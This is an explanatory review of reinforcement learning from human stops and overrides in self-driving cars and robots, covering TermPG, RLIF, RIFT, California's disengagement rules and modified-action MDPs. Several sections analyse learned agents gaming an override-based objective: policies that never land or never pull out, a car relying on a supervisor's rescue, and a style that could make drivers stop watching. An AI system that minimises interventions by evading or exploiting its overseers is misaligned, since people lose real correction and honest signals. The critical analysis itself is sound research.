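The bound gives a rate of improvement, but it is too loose for estimating how much driving a designer needs. With 100 states, 3 actions, 100 steps, L = 5 and κ as low as 57, the formula in the appendix guarantees an error below 0.25 only after more than 10¹⁵ visits. Real estimates should converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

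### Giving unfamiliar driving the benefit of the doubt

Once the costs are known, planning is fairly simple. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the car can choose the best next action from the current state and the running total of costs, without a record of the whole drive.

While its cost estimates are still uncertain, the car can wrongly learn to avoid a harmless action. Suppose it tries an unfamiliar lane change once and the passenger happens to stop the ride. The estimated cost of lane changes rises, so the car avoids them and never gathers the data that would correct the estimate. *TermCRL*, the paper's theoretical algorithm, counters this with optimism. Before each drive, it subtracts a margin from every estimated cost and adds one to every estimated reward, with the largest margins for actions it has rarely tried. It then plans as if these adjusted values were true, drives, and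 updates the estimates. The margins shrink as evidence accumulates, so the car can retry harmless actions without continuing to favour bad ones.

The paper measures the algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward it loses over K drives compared with a car that knew the costs and drove optimally from the start. With high probability,

Regret(K) ≤ constant × √(κ S² A² H⁸·⁵ L³ K log³(SAHK/δ))

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound grows with √K, so the guaranteed average loss per drive falls toward zero. Long drives are expensive, since doubling H multiplies the bound by about 19. Tennenholtz and colleagues say it is unclear whether another method could depend less on κ. They also raise the possibility that a car might not need an accurate cost for every state in order to drive well, which seems likely, as a good policy rarely visits most of the bad ones.

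### TermPG, step by step

A real car has far too many states for a table of costs, so *TermPG*, the practical version, uses neural networks instead. It adds them to a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the policy toward actions that led to more reward. The experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization as the policy gradient method.

The car drives a batch of episodes with its current policy. TermPG then cuts each episode into overlapping windows, one ending at each step and reaching back at most w steps. If the passenger stops the car at step 50, the drive yields 49 windows labelled "no stop" and one labelled "stop". A drive that runs its full length yields only "no stop" windows. Because each window covers the car's recent behaviour, the learner doesn't have to attribute a stop to the last manoeuvre. It also trains on the "no stop" windows, so it doesn't learn only from drives that went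 wrong. The window also drops the assumption that passengers never forget, since it excludes anything older than w steps.

Three neural networks then learn the costs. Each one assigns a cost to every step in a window, adds up the costs, subtracts its own estimate of b and predicts whether the window ends in a stop. The networks train on different random samples of past drives, so their outputs tend to be similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones.

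For every step, TermPG takes the lowest of the three estimates and adds these up over the window. This plays the same role as the margins in TermCRL and keeps the car from giving up on an action after a few unlucky stops. It is a rather strong form of optimism. Suppose the networks estimate the costs of three steps as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
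| Network A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Network B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Network C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lowest at each step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The total that TermPG uses is lower than any network's own total, and over a window of 30 steps the gap can become large.

TermPG next adds this total to the policy's state. Without it, when the car is behind a van, the state is the same whether the car's passenger is calm or about to press the button, and the value estimate averages the two cases. Adding the total lets the policy drive more gently when the total is high.

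The last part is the discount. A constant discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on expected reward as a 1% chance at every step that the drive ends. TermPG replaces this fixed chance with the predicted one:

γ = 1 − ρ(C − b)

where C is the optimistic total. With b = 4, later rewards keep 98% of their value per step when the passenger is calm, 88% after four harsh manoeuvres and 50% after eight. The learner can therefore take account of the risk of a stop even on drives that happened to escape one. Lucky drives would otherwise make harsh driving look better than it is, and unlucky ones would make harmless driving look worse. Because C is optimistic, the car also looks further ahead in unfamiliar situations, which encourages it to try them. A stop should enter the estimate only once, though. If the learner also set the value after each recorded stop to zero, it would count the same risk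 twice, and the published description leaves open how it handles that step.

Tennenholtz and colleagues misstate this discount when they introduce the model. They write that if all costs are zero, the TerMDP becomes an ordinary problem with discount factor ρ(−b). But ρ(−b) is the chance of a stop, and the discount factor should be the chance of surviving, 1 − ρ(−b). With b = 4, their version gives 0.018 instead of 0.982, so the car would give almost no weight to rewards beyond the present step. The mistake also appears in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, but it doesn't affect the method because TermPG uses the correct formula.

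### Coins on a five-lane road

To test TermPG, Tennenholtz and colleagues built *Backseat Driver*, a video game with an endless five-lane road. The car can move one lane left, move one lane right or stay in its lane, but it can't brake or accelerate. At each step, it earns a reward of 0.1 for every car behind it on the screen, which encourages overtaking. A crash ends the episode. The policy's input is a stack of the last four top-down maps, which show the cars and coins in simple form.

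In the first experiment, coins represent things a passenger dislikes but the car isn't told about. Each coin adds 1 to the hidden total, b is 6, and the simulated passenger forgets coins after 30 decisions. One coin in the last 30 decisions gives a 0.7% chance of a stop at each step, three give 4.7%, and six give 50%. The car can see the coins, but it can learn to avoid them only from the stops.

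The researchers also gave a hidden cost to each of four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The cost came from bullets passing right next to the player in Space Invaders, staying at middle depth in Seaquest, holding the paddle at the edge of the screen in Breakout, and standing next to an enemy in Asterix. In two of these games, the cost tends to arise when the player is in danger, so a player who avoids it also tends to survive longer.

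The three baselines were an ordinary policy gradient that ignores stops, one with a memory of the past, and one with a fixed penalty for each stop. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, excluding penalties. "Simulated people" refers to the second driving experiment, described below.

| Method | Coins | Simulated people | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
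| Policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| With memory | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| With a penalty per stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| TermPG with a penalty per stop | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| TermPG with estimated cost subtracted from reward | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| TermPG without optimism | 7.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
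| TermPG with a constant discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| TermPG, window half as long | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| TermPG, window twice as long | 8.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

TermPG beat every baseline on all six tasks, though sometimes by a small margin. In the coin experiment, its reward was double that of the best baseline according to the text, but 47% higher (8.7 against 5.9) according to the table. The baseline with memory had all the information it needed to work out the hidden total, yet it did worse than the baseline that ignored stops, so estimating the costs explicitly seems to help. Training took 67% longer on average.

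Subtracting the estimated cost from the reward gave the best result in three tasks and hurt performance in the other three. The researchers recommend tuning such penalties for each task, although the method was meant to spare designers that kind of trial and error.

Optimism mattered a lot in Breakout and Space Invaders but made no clear difference in the driving game. A more direct version, which gave the car a bonus for going where the networks disagreed, mostly lowered the scores. On every task, TermPG did about as well with a window twice the true length as with the correct one, or better. This is reassuring because nobody knows how long a real passenger remembers a jolt.

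Most of TermPG's advantage came from the varying discount. With a constant discount of 0.99, TermPG still had the learned costs and the running total, but it lost to the best baseline on five of the six tasks. However, some of the advantage may come from giving more weight to distant rewards. With b = 6 and no recent costs, the varying discount should be about 0.9975, so a reward 100 steps ahead keeps 78% of its value. The baselines also used 0.99, which leaves 37%. The paper doesn't report a baseline with a constant discount of 0.9975, which would have settled the question.

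The coin experiment also favours TermPG because the simulated passenger follows the same formula that TermPG fits. The score measures overtaking, and the paper doesn't report how many coins the trained cars collected or how often the passenger stopped them, so the longer, higher-scoring drives are only indirect evidence that hidden discomfort fell.

### Five people who watched recordings

In the second driving experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a car in the game without interruptions, saved copies at different stages of training and recorded more than 5,000 drives, ranging from random to expert. Five people watched a random selection and stopped the playback when the driving became uncomfortable. They stopped it 512 times, often when the car switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason.

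The researchers trained a model to predict these stops, found that a window of 35 decisions fitted best, and put the model into the game as a simulated passenger. TermPG scored 8.3, against 7.4 for the baseline, which was penalized for each stop. The standard deviations over the five runs were 1.3 and 1.7, so this difference could well be due to chance. Subtracting the estimated cost from the reward raised TermPG's score to 11.8, a much clearer lead over the baseline, although the researchers write that this penalty made little difference.

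The paper claims too much when it cites this experiment as evidence that the additive model can express real human behaviour. No person rode in or watched the cars that TermPG trained. The simulated passenger also seems to have the same additive form as the model under test, since the paper plots how far TermPG's estimated costs are from that passenger's costs. If so, the experiment can show that TermPG recovers the costs of an additive passenger fitted to human data, but not that people behave additively. The instructions may also have encouraged additive behaviour, because they asked people to stop the car in situations of "continual discomfort".

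Still, the data show that people disliked pointless weaving. The designers had rewarded only overtaking, so the reward did not include this preference.

### How well the model fits a passenger

The TerMDP assumes one observer with a stable b, but the five supervisors were combined into a single simulated passenger. Mixing people causes larger errors here than in a model of single overrides. Suppose half of all passengers have b = 2, half have b = 6, and ordinary driving has zero discomfort cost for everyone. At the first step, 6.1% of them stop the car. After 30 steps of ordinary driving, almost all those with b = 2 have left, and the chance of a stop is about 0.5%. A learner that assumes a single passenger will conclude that those 30 steps have a total cost of −2.5, which five harsh manoeuvres at 0.5 each would only cancel out. Fitting a separate b for each passenger would again fix this.

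Additive costs model a passenger whose discomfort builds gradually better than one who is suddenly frightened. If a near miss adds 4 to the total cost and b is 4, the passenger has a 50% chance of stopping the car at that step. Because the cost stays in the total, the chance is still 50% at each later step in the window. Over a window of 30 decisions, the chance that the passenger never stops the car is about one in a billion. Real passengers surely let a near miss pass more often than that. The sum also treats two jolts a second apart the same as two jolts at opposite ends of the window.

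On the other hand, adding up recent costs copes well with slow reactions. The passengers in Goldman and colleagues' simulated taxi sometimes complained seven seconds after the event. A long enough window includes the cause of such a complaint, which a learner that uses only data from the moment of the stop would miss. Over many drives, the learner can identify the cause because it recurs across the "stop" windows.

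The model does not account for inattention, so it treats every step without an interruption as evidence of a low total cost, even if the passenger was asleep. In the theoretical version, which learns a separate cost for each step, a passenger who always dozes off halfway would make harsh driving in the second half look harmless. TermPG uses the same costs throughout the drive, so it would spread the error over the whole ride.

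Even a correct estimate of discomfort doesn't ensure a comfortable ride, because discomfort lowers the car's expected reward only by shortening the drive. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and collecting reward are aligned goals, since a longer drive earns more. But this objective gives patient passengers less protection. The first harsh manoeuvre raises the chance of a stop by 1.1 points when b is 4 but by only 0.16 points when b is 6, so the incentive to avoid it is about a seventh as large for the passenger who rarely complains. The car also has little incentive to brake gently just before the destination, when a stop would forfeit little reward.

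### Later versions of the model

Some of the same researchers relaxed the assumption about memory a year later. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, replace the plain sum with one that fades:

cₕ + α cₕ₋₁ + α² cₕ₋₂ + …

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives back the sum in the TerMDP. With α = 0.9, the near miss that cost 4 would count as 1.4 ten steps later, and the chance of a stop would have fallen from 50% to about 7%. This is more plausible than a window that remembers everything in full for 30 decisions and then forgets it at once.

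The later model also allows a wider range of human responses. The accumulated history determines the chance of moving into each of several "contexts", which have their own rewards and rules for what happens next. An override could be a context in which the human drives for a while, so it wouldn't have to end the episode. Drivers who briefly take control are one of the paper's examples, but its experiments use film recommendations, where the hidden quantity is a user's satisfaction with the system.

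Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, also let the drive continue. The human can take over at any step, incurs a fixed penalty, drives for a fixed number of steps and then hands control back. They keep the car's policy fixed and don't try to infer hidden discomfort. Their aim is to teach the human when to step in.

Their experiment is still relevant to the original model. They built a simulated highway car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only slowed down. Each of 160 participants watched five example drives. Some saw drives that a program had chosen to make the car's behaviour easy to predict, and others saw a less informative selection. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and picked the one in each pair in which they would take control. People who had seen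 the more informative drives more often picked the scene in which the car was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

The cars in the paused scenes drove the same way for both groups, so the difference came from what people expected the car to do. The costs in a TerMDP depend only on what the car has done, not on what passengers expect. If passengers come to know the car better and stop it at different moments, the learned costs will change as if the driving had become more or less comfortable. The participants only answered questions about paused scenes, and neither follow-up tests the additive cost model on people riding in a car.

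## Treating fewer overrides as the goal

Estimating hidden discomfort requires a model of the passenger, and errors in that model cause errors in the estimate. A designer can avoid the model by penalizing each override and training the car to provoke as few as possible. Luo, Dong and colleagues built *RLIF* on this idea.

### A reward made only of overrides

In RLIF, the reward is −1 for the step just before a human takes over and 0 for every other step. It does not depend on speed, comfort or reaching the destination. The human may drive for a few steps and then hand back control. The learner stores all the steps, including the human's, and trains on them with an off-policy method based on Soft Actor-Critic.

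The discount factor carries the penalty back to the actions that led to the override. Suppose the car behind the delivery van starts braking hard and the driver presses the accelerator a second later. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the first moment of hard braking has a value of about −0.9. Braking earlier and more gently has a value of 0 if the driver accepts it, so the learner can learn to brake that way without copying the driver's use of the pedal.

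Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while a car trained to avoid overrides has an incentive to stay out of the situation. But a car that rushes up to the obstacle and slams on the brakes an instant before the driver would have also earns a reward of 0. RLIF favors staying out of the situation only if the driver overrides the car for braking late.

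Because the learner doesn't have to imitate the supervisor, it can end up driving better than the supervisor does. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on its loss, meaning how far its value falls short of the best possible:

loss ≤ min(loss of the supervisor's own driving, loss of the supervisor's standard) + δε / (1 − γ)

The "standard" is the policy whose values the supervisor uses to judge the car. The supervisor tolerates actions that fall short by up to δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or the standard. If δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5, while perfect driving is worth at most 100.

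The proof assumes that the supervisor applies the standard in every state, intervenes more than half the time when an action falls short of it, and would not object to their own driving. Under those assumptions, the car does about as well as the supervisor's driving or the standard, whichever is better. It can therefore outperform a supervisor who judges driving better than they drive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will outperform both the supervisor and the standard. Luo and colleagues also conclude that RLIF is at least as good as copying the supervisor, but their proof compares only the two methods' worst-case bounds.

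### Bad walkers with good judgement

The experiments used three simulated robots: a hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Programs of varying skill served as supervisors. They usually took over when their own action looked better by a set margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. The experiments also ran HG-DAgger, which trains the robot to copy the supervisor's corrections, for comparison.

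| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, overrides based on value | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The pen scores are success rates in percent, and the others are relative to a reference expert at 100. The walker supervised by a program at the 20% level reached 103, but the values that determined when this program stepped in came from a policy at the 110% level. With values from a 60% policy, the walker scored 67, and with values from a 10% policy, it scored 34. The walker learned from the timing of the program's interventions and didn't have to copy its poor walking. Passengers may often have good judgement but poor driving skill, since someone who can't drive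 is still the best judge of whether a stop was uncomfortable.

The robots also started with 10 or 50 recordings of expert performance, which entered the data with a reward of 0. These recordings may explain why the hopper still scored 75 under the weakest supervisor with random overrides, which carry no information about the task. A hopper trained only to copy the recordings scored 65. RLIF didn't win every comparison. Copying works well when an expert controls most of the steps, and HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, scored 113 when the best walker supervisor took over at random for about 85% of them.

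Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. The arm began with five poor demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, it fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test attempts. In a separate task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. None of the experiments involved driving, and the robot-arm attempts lasted at most five seconds each. In such a task, a robot can't avoid an override for long by doing nothing useful, because the person is watching for progress.

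### The car that never pulls out

A car on the road can avoid overrides by doing very little. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa explain why avoiding overrides usually leaves the task underspecified. They describe a policy by its *state-action visitation*, the share of discounted time it spends taking each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

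The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy road. At each step it can wait, pull out into a safe gap or lunge into a narrow one. The driver overrides every lunge and then lets the car drive on. With γ = 0.99, the shares for three simple policies are:

| Policy | Waiting | Pulling out safely | Lunging | Driving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always waits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
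| Pulls out safely at once | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Lunges at once | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Every other policy, such as waiting for a while before pulling out, gives a weighted average of these rows. The possible visitations therefore form a triangle with the three policies at its corners. Only lunging causes overrides, so there are none along the edge between always waiting and pulling out safely at once. A learner trained only to minimize overrides is therefore as likely to be rewarded for always waiting as for pulling out safely.

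With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid in many dimensions. The average chance of an override is a weighted sum of the visitation shares, so policies with the same chance lie on a flat surface. The policies with the lowest chance therefore occupy a single corner, an edge or a whole side of the solid, each of which is called a *face*. All the policies on that face avoid overrides equally well. This picture is exact only if the learner can choose any policy, including ones that act at random. The policies that a neural network can represent may form a more complicated shape.

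The size of the face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor overrides every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids overrides, and the face is a single point. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, almost any policy that avoids that action also avoids overrides. Pronovost and colleagues call overrides *informative* when all the policies that avoid them are about equally good at the real task. In the junction example, overrides would be much more informative if the driver also pressed the accelerator when the car waited needlessly. A passenger with only a stop button can't correct needless waiting, because the car is already stopped.

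The researchers demonstrate the problem with Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft from their termination test. In one version, the supervisor stops the flight only if the craft descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so the craft never landed. Its behaviour also varied a good deal between training runs, as one would expect when several behaviours satisfy the objective equally well.

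The version of RLIF in this test had less to learn from than the original. Each override ended the flight, so the data contained no corrective actions. The test also followed the published procedure in starting with an empty dataset, while Luo and colleagues started with expert recordings. These differences may have made RLIF look worse than it would with a human who takes over and shows the craft how to land. They don't affect the geometric argument, which applies to any learner whose only goal is to avoid overrides.

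### Staying close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning*, or RIFT. It starts from the prior policy π₀ and penalises both overrides and departures from that policy. The learner maximises

J(π) = E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

Here φ is the probability that the supervisor overrides the action, and ω is the weight of the second penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the policies agree. If the prior policy brakes gently 10% of the time in some state and the new one always does, D is ln 10, or about 2.3, in that state.

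The improvement guarantee follows from comparing the best policy under J with the prior policy, which has a departure penalty of zero. The best policy must score at least as well as the prior policy, and it can offset its own departure penalty only by reducing overrides. It therefore provokes no more overrides than the prior policy, and strictly fewer unless the prior policy already provokes as few as possible. The proof assumes that the learner can choose any policy and finds the exact optimum, and that the supervisor's chance of intervening depends only on the current state and action and stays the same during training. The guarantee applies only to overrides, and fewer overrides do not necessarily mean better driving.

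When ω is very small, RIFT in effect picks the policy closest to the prior one among those that avoid overrides. Suppose that at the junction the prior policy waits on 50% of steps, pulls out safely on 30% and lunges on 20%. Under RIFT, the car stops lunging and pulls out safely on about 50% of steps. RLIF has no prior policy in its objective, but its learning method adds a small bonus for varied actions. If driving on offers no further choices, this bonus alone would make the car pull out on only about 3% of steps, because a waiting car can still choose between waiting and pulling out at the next step. Neither objective explicitly includes joining the road, but the prior policy gives some indication of that goal.

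The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulated walker and a simulated running robot. The supervisor was a program that stepped in when an action's value fell more than a margin B below that of the best action. As B grows, the overrides become less informative and more mistakes pass. RIFT improved the prior policy across the range of B, while RLIF did well mainly when B was small. On the running robot, RLIF produced a gait that bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

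The lander tests also included supervisors who were late or made mistakes. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps where it should intervene | 31% | 99% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

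The researchers write that RIFT still has a statistically significant advantage under extreme noise, but the two methods are practically tied in the last row. The results for late supervisors are the most encouraging for driving, where people also react late. However, the setup favored RIFT because the prior policies had learned from demonstrations by the same expert that supervised them, so they were already directed toward landing. All the supervisors were programs, and none of the tasks involved driving.

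### When the prior policy is wrong

A poor prior policy can make RIFT useless. Pronovost and colleagues trained one from scratch with avoiding overrides as its only goal. It landed successfully about half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that, because the prior policy contained no information that the overrides didn't already provide.

Reducing overrides can even make the car more timid. Suppose the prior policy at the junction waits on 98% of steps, pulls out safely on 1% and lunges on 1%. At ten decisions a second, it waits an average of 5 seconds. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the lunges and the override rate falls to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the average wait rises to 6.4 seconds, which lengthens the queue behind the car.

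Training a car to reduce overrides can also leave the ride uncomfortable. With the lander's settings, the departure penalty is roughly 0.2 times the squared distance between the new action and the prior policy's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose −1 is full braking and the prior policy brakes fully for ten steps. Braking half as hard incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the driver overrides 40% of the hard stops and none of the gentle ones, the change prevents only 0.4 of an override on average, which is less than the penalty, so the car would soften its braking only slightly. Making ω ten times smaller would fix this case, and the researchers found that the lander performed nearly as well as possible over a range of one or two powers of ten. But no setting of ω helps a driver who tolerates harsh stops without overriding, because the objective then contains no penalty for braking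 hard and a small one for braking gently.

In the lander tests, some of the programmed supervisors checked only the craft's horizontal motion. RIFT's remaining failures under these supervisors were crashes into the ground, which the supervisors ignored because they had no rule against them. Similarly, if a driver overrides a car only for weaving, the car might learn to weave less but still brake too late.

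The learner can still discover behavior beyond the prior policy. In another test, the supervisor objected to descent speeds that the expert used. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after missing the landing area. A passenger who objects often enough might therefore get a gentler ride than anyone had demonstrated.

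Choosing a different starting point can't solve the problem in general. Whenever more than one visitation avoids overrides, any fixed rule for choosing among them will be wrong for some passenger. This is because any alternative to the rule's choice takes some action more often or less often, and the alternative is better for a passenger who cares only about that action and wants that change. Pronovost and colleagues note that a designer who knows more about the task can add that knowledge to the objective as a further reward. For the car at the junction, even a small reward for progress would be enough. The designer is then writing rewards by hand again, but the reward only has to distinguish among policies that people already tolerate.

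### What a falling override rate measures

Engineers also use override rates to measure progress, but a falling rate doesn't always mean that a policy has learned its task. In the lander tests with simple supervisors, both methods learned to avoid overrides, but only RIFT learned to land. Override rates alone would have shown similar progress for both. The researchers could tell them apart because they also switched off the supervisor and counted each policy's successful landings, a test that is much riskier on a public road.

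The lander's supervisor at least applied the same rule throughout. Real drivers come to trust the car or stop watching it, and companies may move their cars to easier roads. The following invented figures are for a car whose policy doesn't change at all:

| | At the start | Six months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of distance driven in town | 50% | 20% |
| Objectionable acts per 100 km in town | 10 | 10 |
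| Objectionable acts per 100 km on motorways | 1 | 1 |
| Share of these that the driver notices | 80% | 60% |
| Share of noticed acts that the driver overrides | 90% | 70% |
| Recorded overrides per 100 km | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The recorded rate has fallen by 70%. Route changes account for a drop of about half the original rate, and the driver's behaviour accounts for the rest of the fall. If the car also trains on these overrides, the problem gets worse, because with a reward of −1 per override, the car avoids the penalty whether the driver is satisfied or inattentive. If some driving style made people look away, the reward would favour it. The guarantee for RIFT excludes this possibility by assuming that the supervisor never changes.

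A fairer test would alternate the old and new policies on the same routes, with the same drivers, without telling them which policy was in use. Trust and inattention would then affect both policies about equally. But when overrides are rare, the test requires a lot of driving. Each policy would have to cover about 45,000 km to distinguish one override per 1,000 km from one per 2,000 km with reasonable confidence. The test would also still favour a car that never pulls out, unless it measured how long the trips took.

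### California drops its disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has decided to abandon the state's reports of miles per disengagement, which have long been a public measure of progress. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV says the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers, so they partly reflected a company's operating decisions and how conservative its safety practices were. Knox and colleagues had criticised miles per disengagement on similar grounds in 2021.

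As written, the old rule was narrower than the department's description of it. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation that occurred after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. This did not clearly require companies to count a takeover prompted by a jerky ride. If companies interpreted the safety condition differently, their figures would not have been comparable.

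The replacement covers takeovers in which a test driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department says stakeholders asked for this measure, partly to avoid burdensome reports of routine deactivations. It should be less sensitive to a driver's caution, but somebody still has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. A car that brakes harshly behind a van while working as designed has presumably not malfunctioned, so the driver's override would go unreported. The count also still depends on an alert driver. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, test drivers are expected to monitor the road and the system and be able to take over at any time, but the definition can't ensure that they pay attention.

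California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other data that companies must report, including collisions, distance travelled, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. These duties depend on the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules also require 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) of testing with a safety driver before a light vehicle can move on to driverless testing. The two policies in the fairer test would together have to cover slightly more than that.

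The hard-braking reports may be more useful for measuring comfort than the old disengagement figures, because a sensor can record a hard stop whether or not anyone objects to it. If a car stopped behind a delivery van and the driver's seat belt locked, the reports would include that stop as long as it was hard enough to meet the definition. But they would also include stops that saved a pedestrian, and a count of hard stops doesn't distinguish between the two.

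## What the car learns when a human's action replaces its own

During supervised testing, a car's driving record includes actions taken by its safety driver. If the car starts to pull out in front of a lorry and the driver brakes, the car ends up in a safe state that its own action would not have led to. The learning algorithm then has to credit that outcome either to the action the car chose or to the one the driver carried out.

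### Two ways to assign the credit

Let a be the action the car chose, such as pulling out, and h the human's action that replaced it, such as braking. The reward for the step is r and the next state is s′. The learner can update the value of the chosen action,

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

or the value of the executed action,

Q(s, h) ← Q(s, h) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, h) ]

Updating the value of the action the car chose gives an accurate estimate of what happens when it tries to pull out with this driver on board. The estimate is wrong for a car with nobody on board, because it includes the effect of the driver's braking.

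Updating the value of the executed action credits the driver's braking but leaves the value of pulling out unchanged. If the driver blocks every dangerous attempt, the learner never observes how one ends and has to estimate the outcome, as it does with truncation.

### The tight gap

Suppose taking a tight gap at a junction earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and causes a crash, with a reward of −100, with probability 0.1. The average reward for taking the gap is −1. Waiting earns 2, so the car should wait.

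Now add a supervisor who prevents 95% of the crashes at no cost to the car, so that a prevented crash counts as 0. If the learner credits outcomes to the chosen action, the tight gap seems to be worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.095 × 0 + 0.005 × (−100) = 8.5

The car learns to take the gap and rely on the supervisor to intervene. It does earn 8.5 on average with this supervisor, but that figure doesn't count the supervisor's effort. If the supervisor leaves, the crash rate rises from 0.5% to 10%.

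Crediting the executed action doesn't help if the supervisor reacts to something missing from the car's state, such as the speed of a half-hidden lorry. The attempts the supervisor rescued then count as braking, and the learner estimates the value of taking the gap from the other 90.5% of attempts, which nearly all went well and average 8.5 / 0.905, or about 9.4.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty c from the chosen action's reward each time the supervisor overrides it. The supervisor overrides 9.5% of attempts, so the value of taking the gap seems to be 8.5 − 0.095c. This is lower than the value of waiting when c exceeds about 68.

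| How the learner scores the tight gap | Apparent value |
| --- | --- |
| No supervisor | −1 |
| Credit to the chosen action | 8.5 |
| Credit to the executed action, supervisor sees more than the car | 9.4 |
| Credit to the chosen action, penalty of 50 | 3.75 |
| Credit to the chosen action, penalty of 100 | −1 |

A penalty of 100 per override, equal to the penalty for a crash, restores the true value whatever share of crashes the supervisor prevents, but only if every override prevents a crash. A nervous supervisor might refuse a wider gap one time in ten, even though it is always safe and taking it earns 10. With a penalty of c per override, that gap is worth 9 − 0.1c, which is −1 when c is 100, so the car would wait at a clear junction. To rank both gaps correctly, c has to lie between about 68 and 70, and a designer is unlikely to pick a value in that range.

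### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that adapt

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) presents a general model of this problem, the *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process*. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a rule P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the car carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a supervisor, this is the policy's own probability of choosing a. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who checks how the car behaves in other states before letting it drive.

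Several common algorithms that otherwise work toward the same policy work toward different ones when someone modifies the actions. The theory assumes that the log contains the executed actions.

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Response to overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The best action available in the next state | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its own policy would choose next | Ignores them |
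| Empirical Sarsa | The action carried out next | Adapts to later overrides, ignores the present one |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each whole policy | Adapts to all of them |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. In the tight-gap example, they would learn to rely on rescue. Q-learning would ideally arrive at −1 and wait, because its target uses the car's best next action, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. *Sarsa* is an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy but ignores overrides, as Q-learning does, so whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine whether it ignores overrides. Soft Actor-Critic resembles Virtual Sarsa in that it draws the next action in its target from its own policy, although the proofs cover only tables of values, not neural networks.

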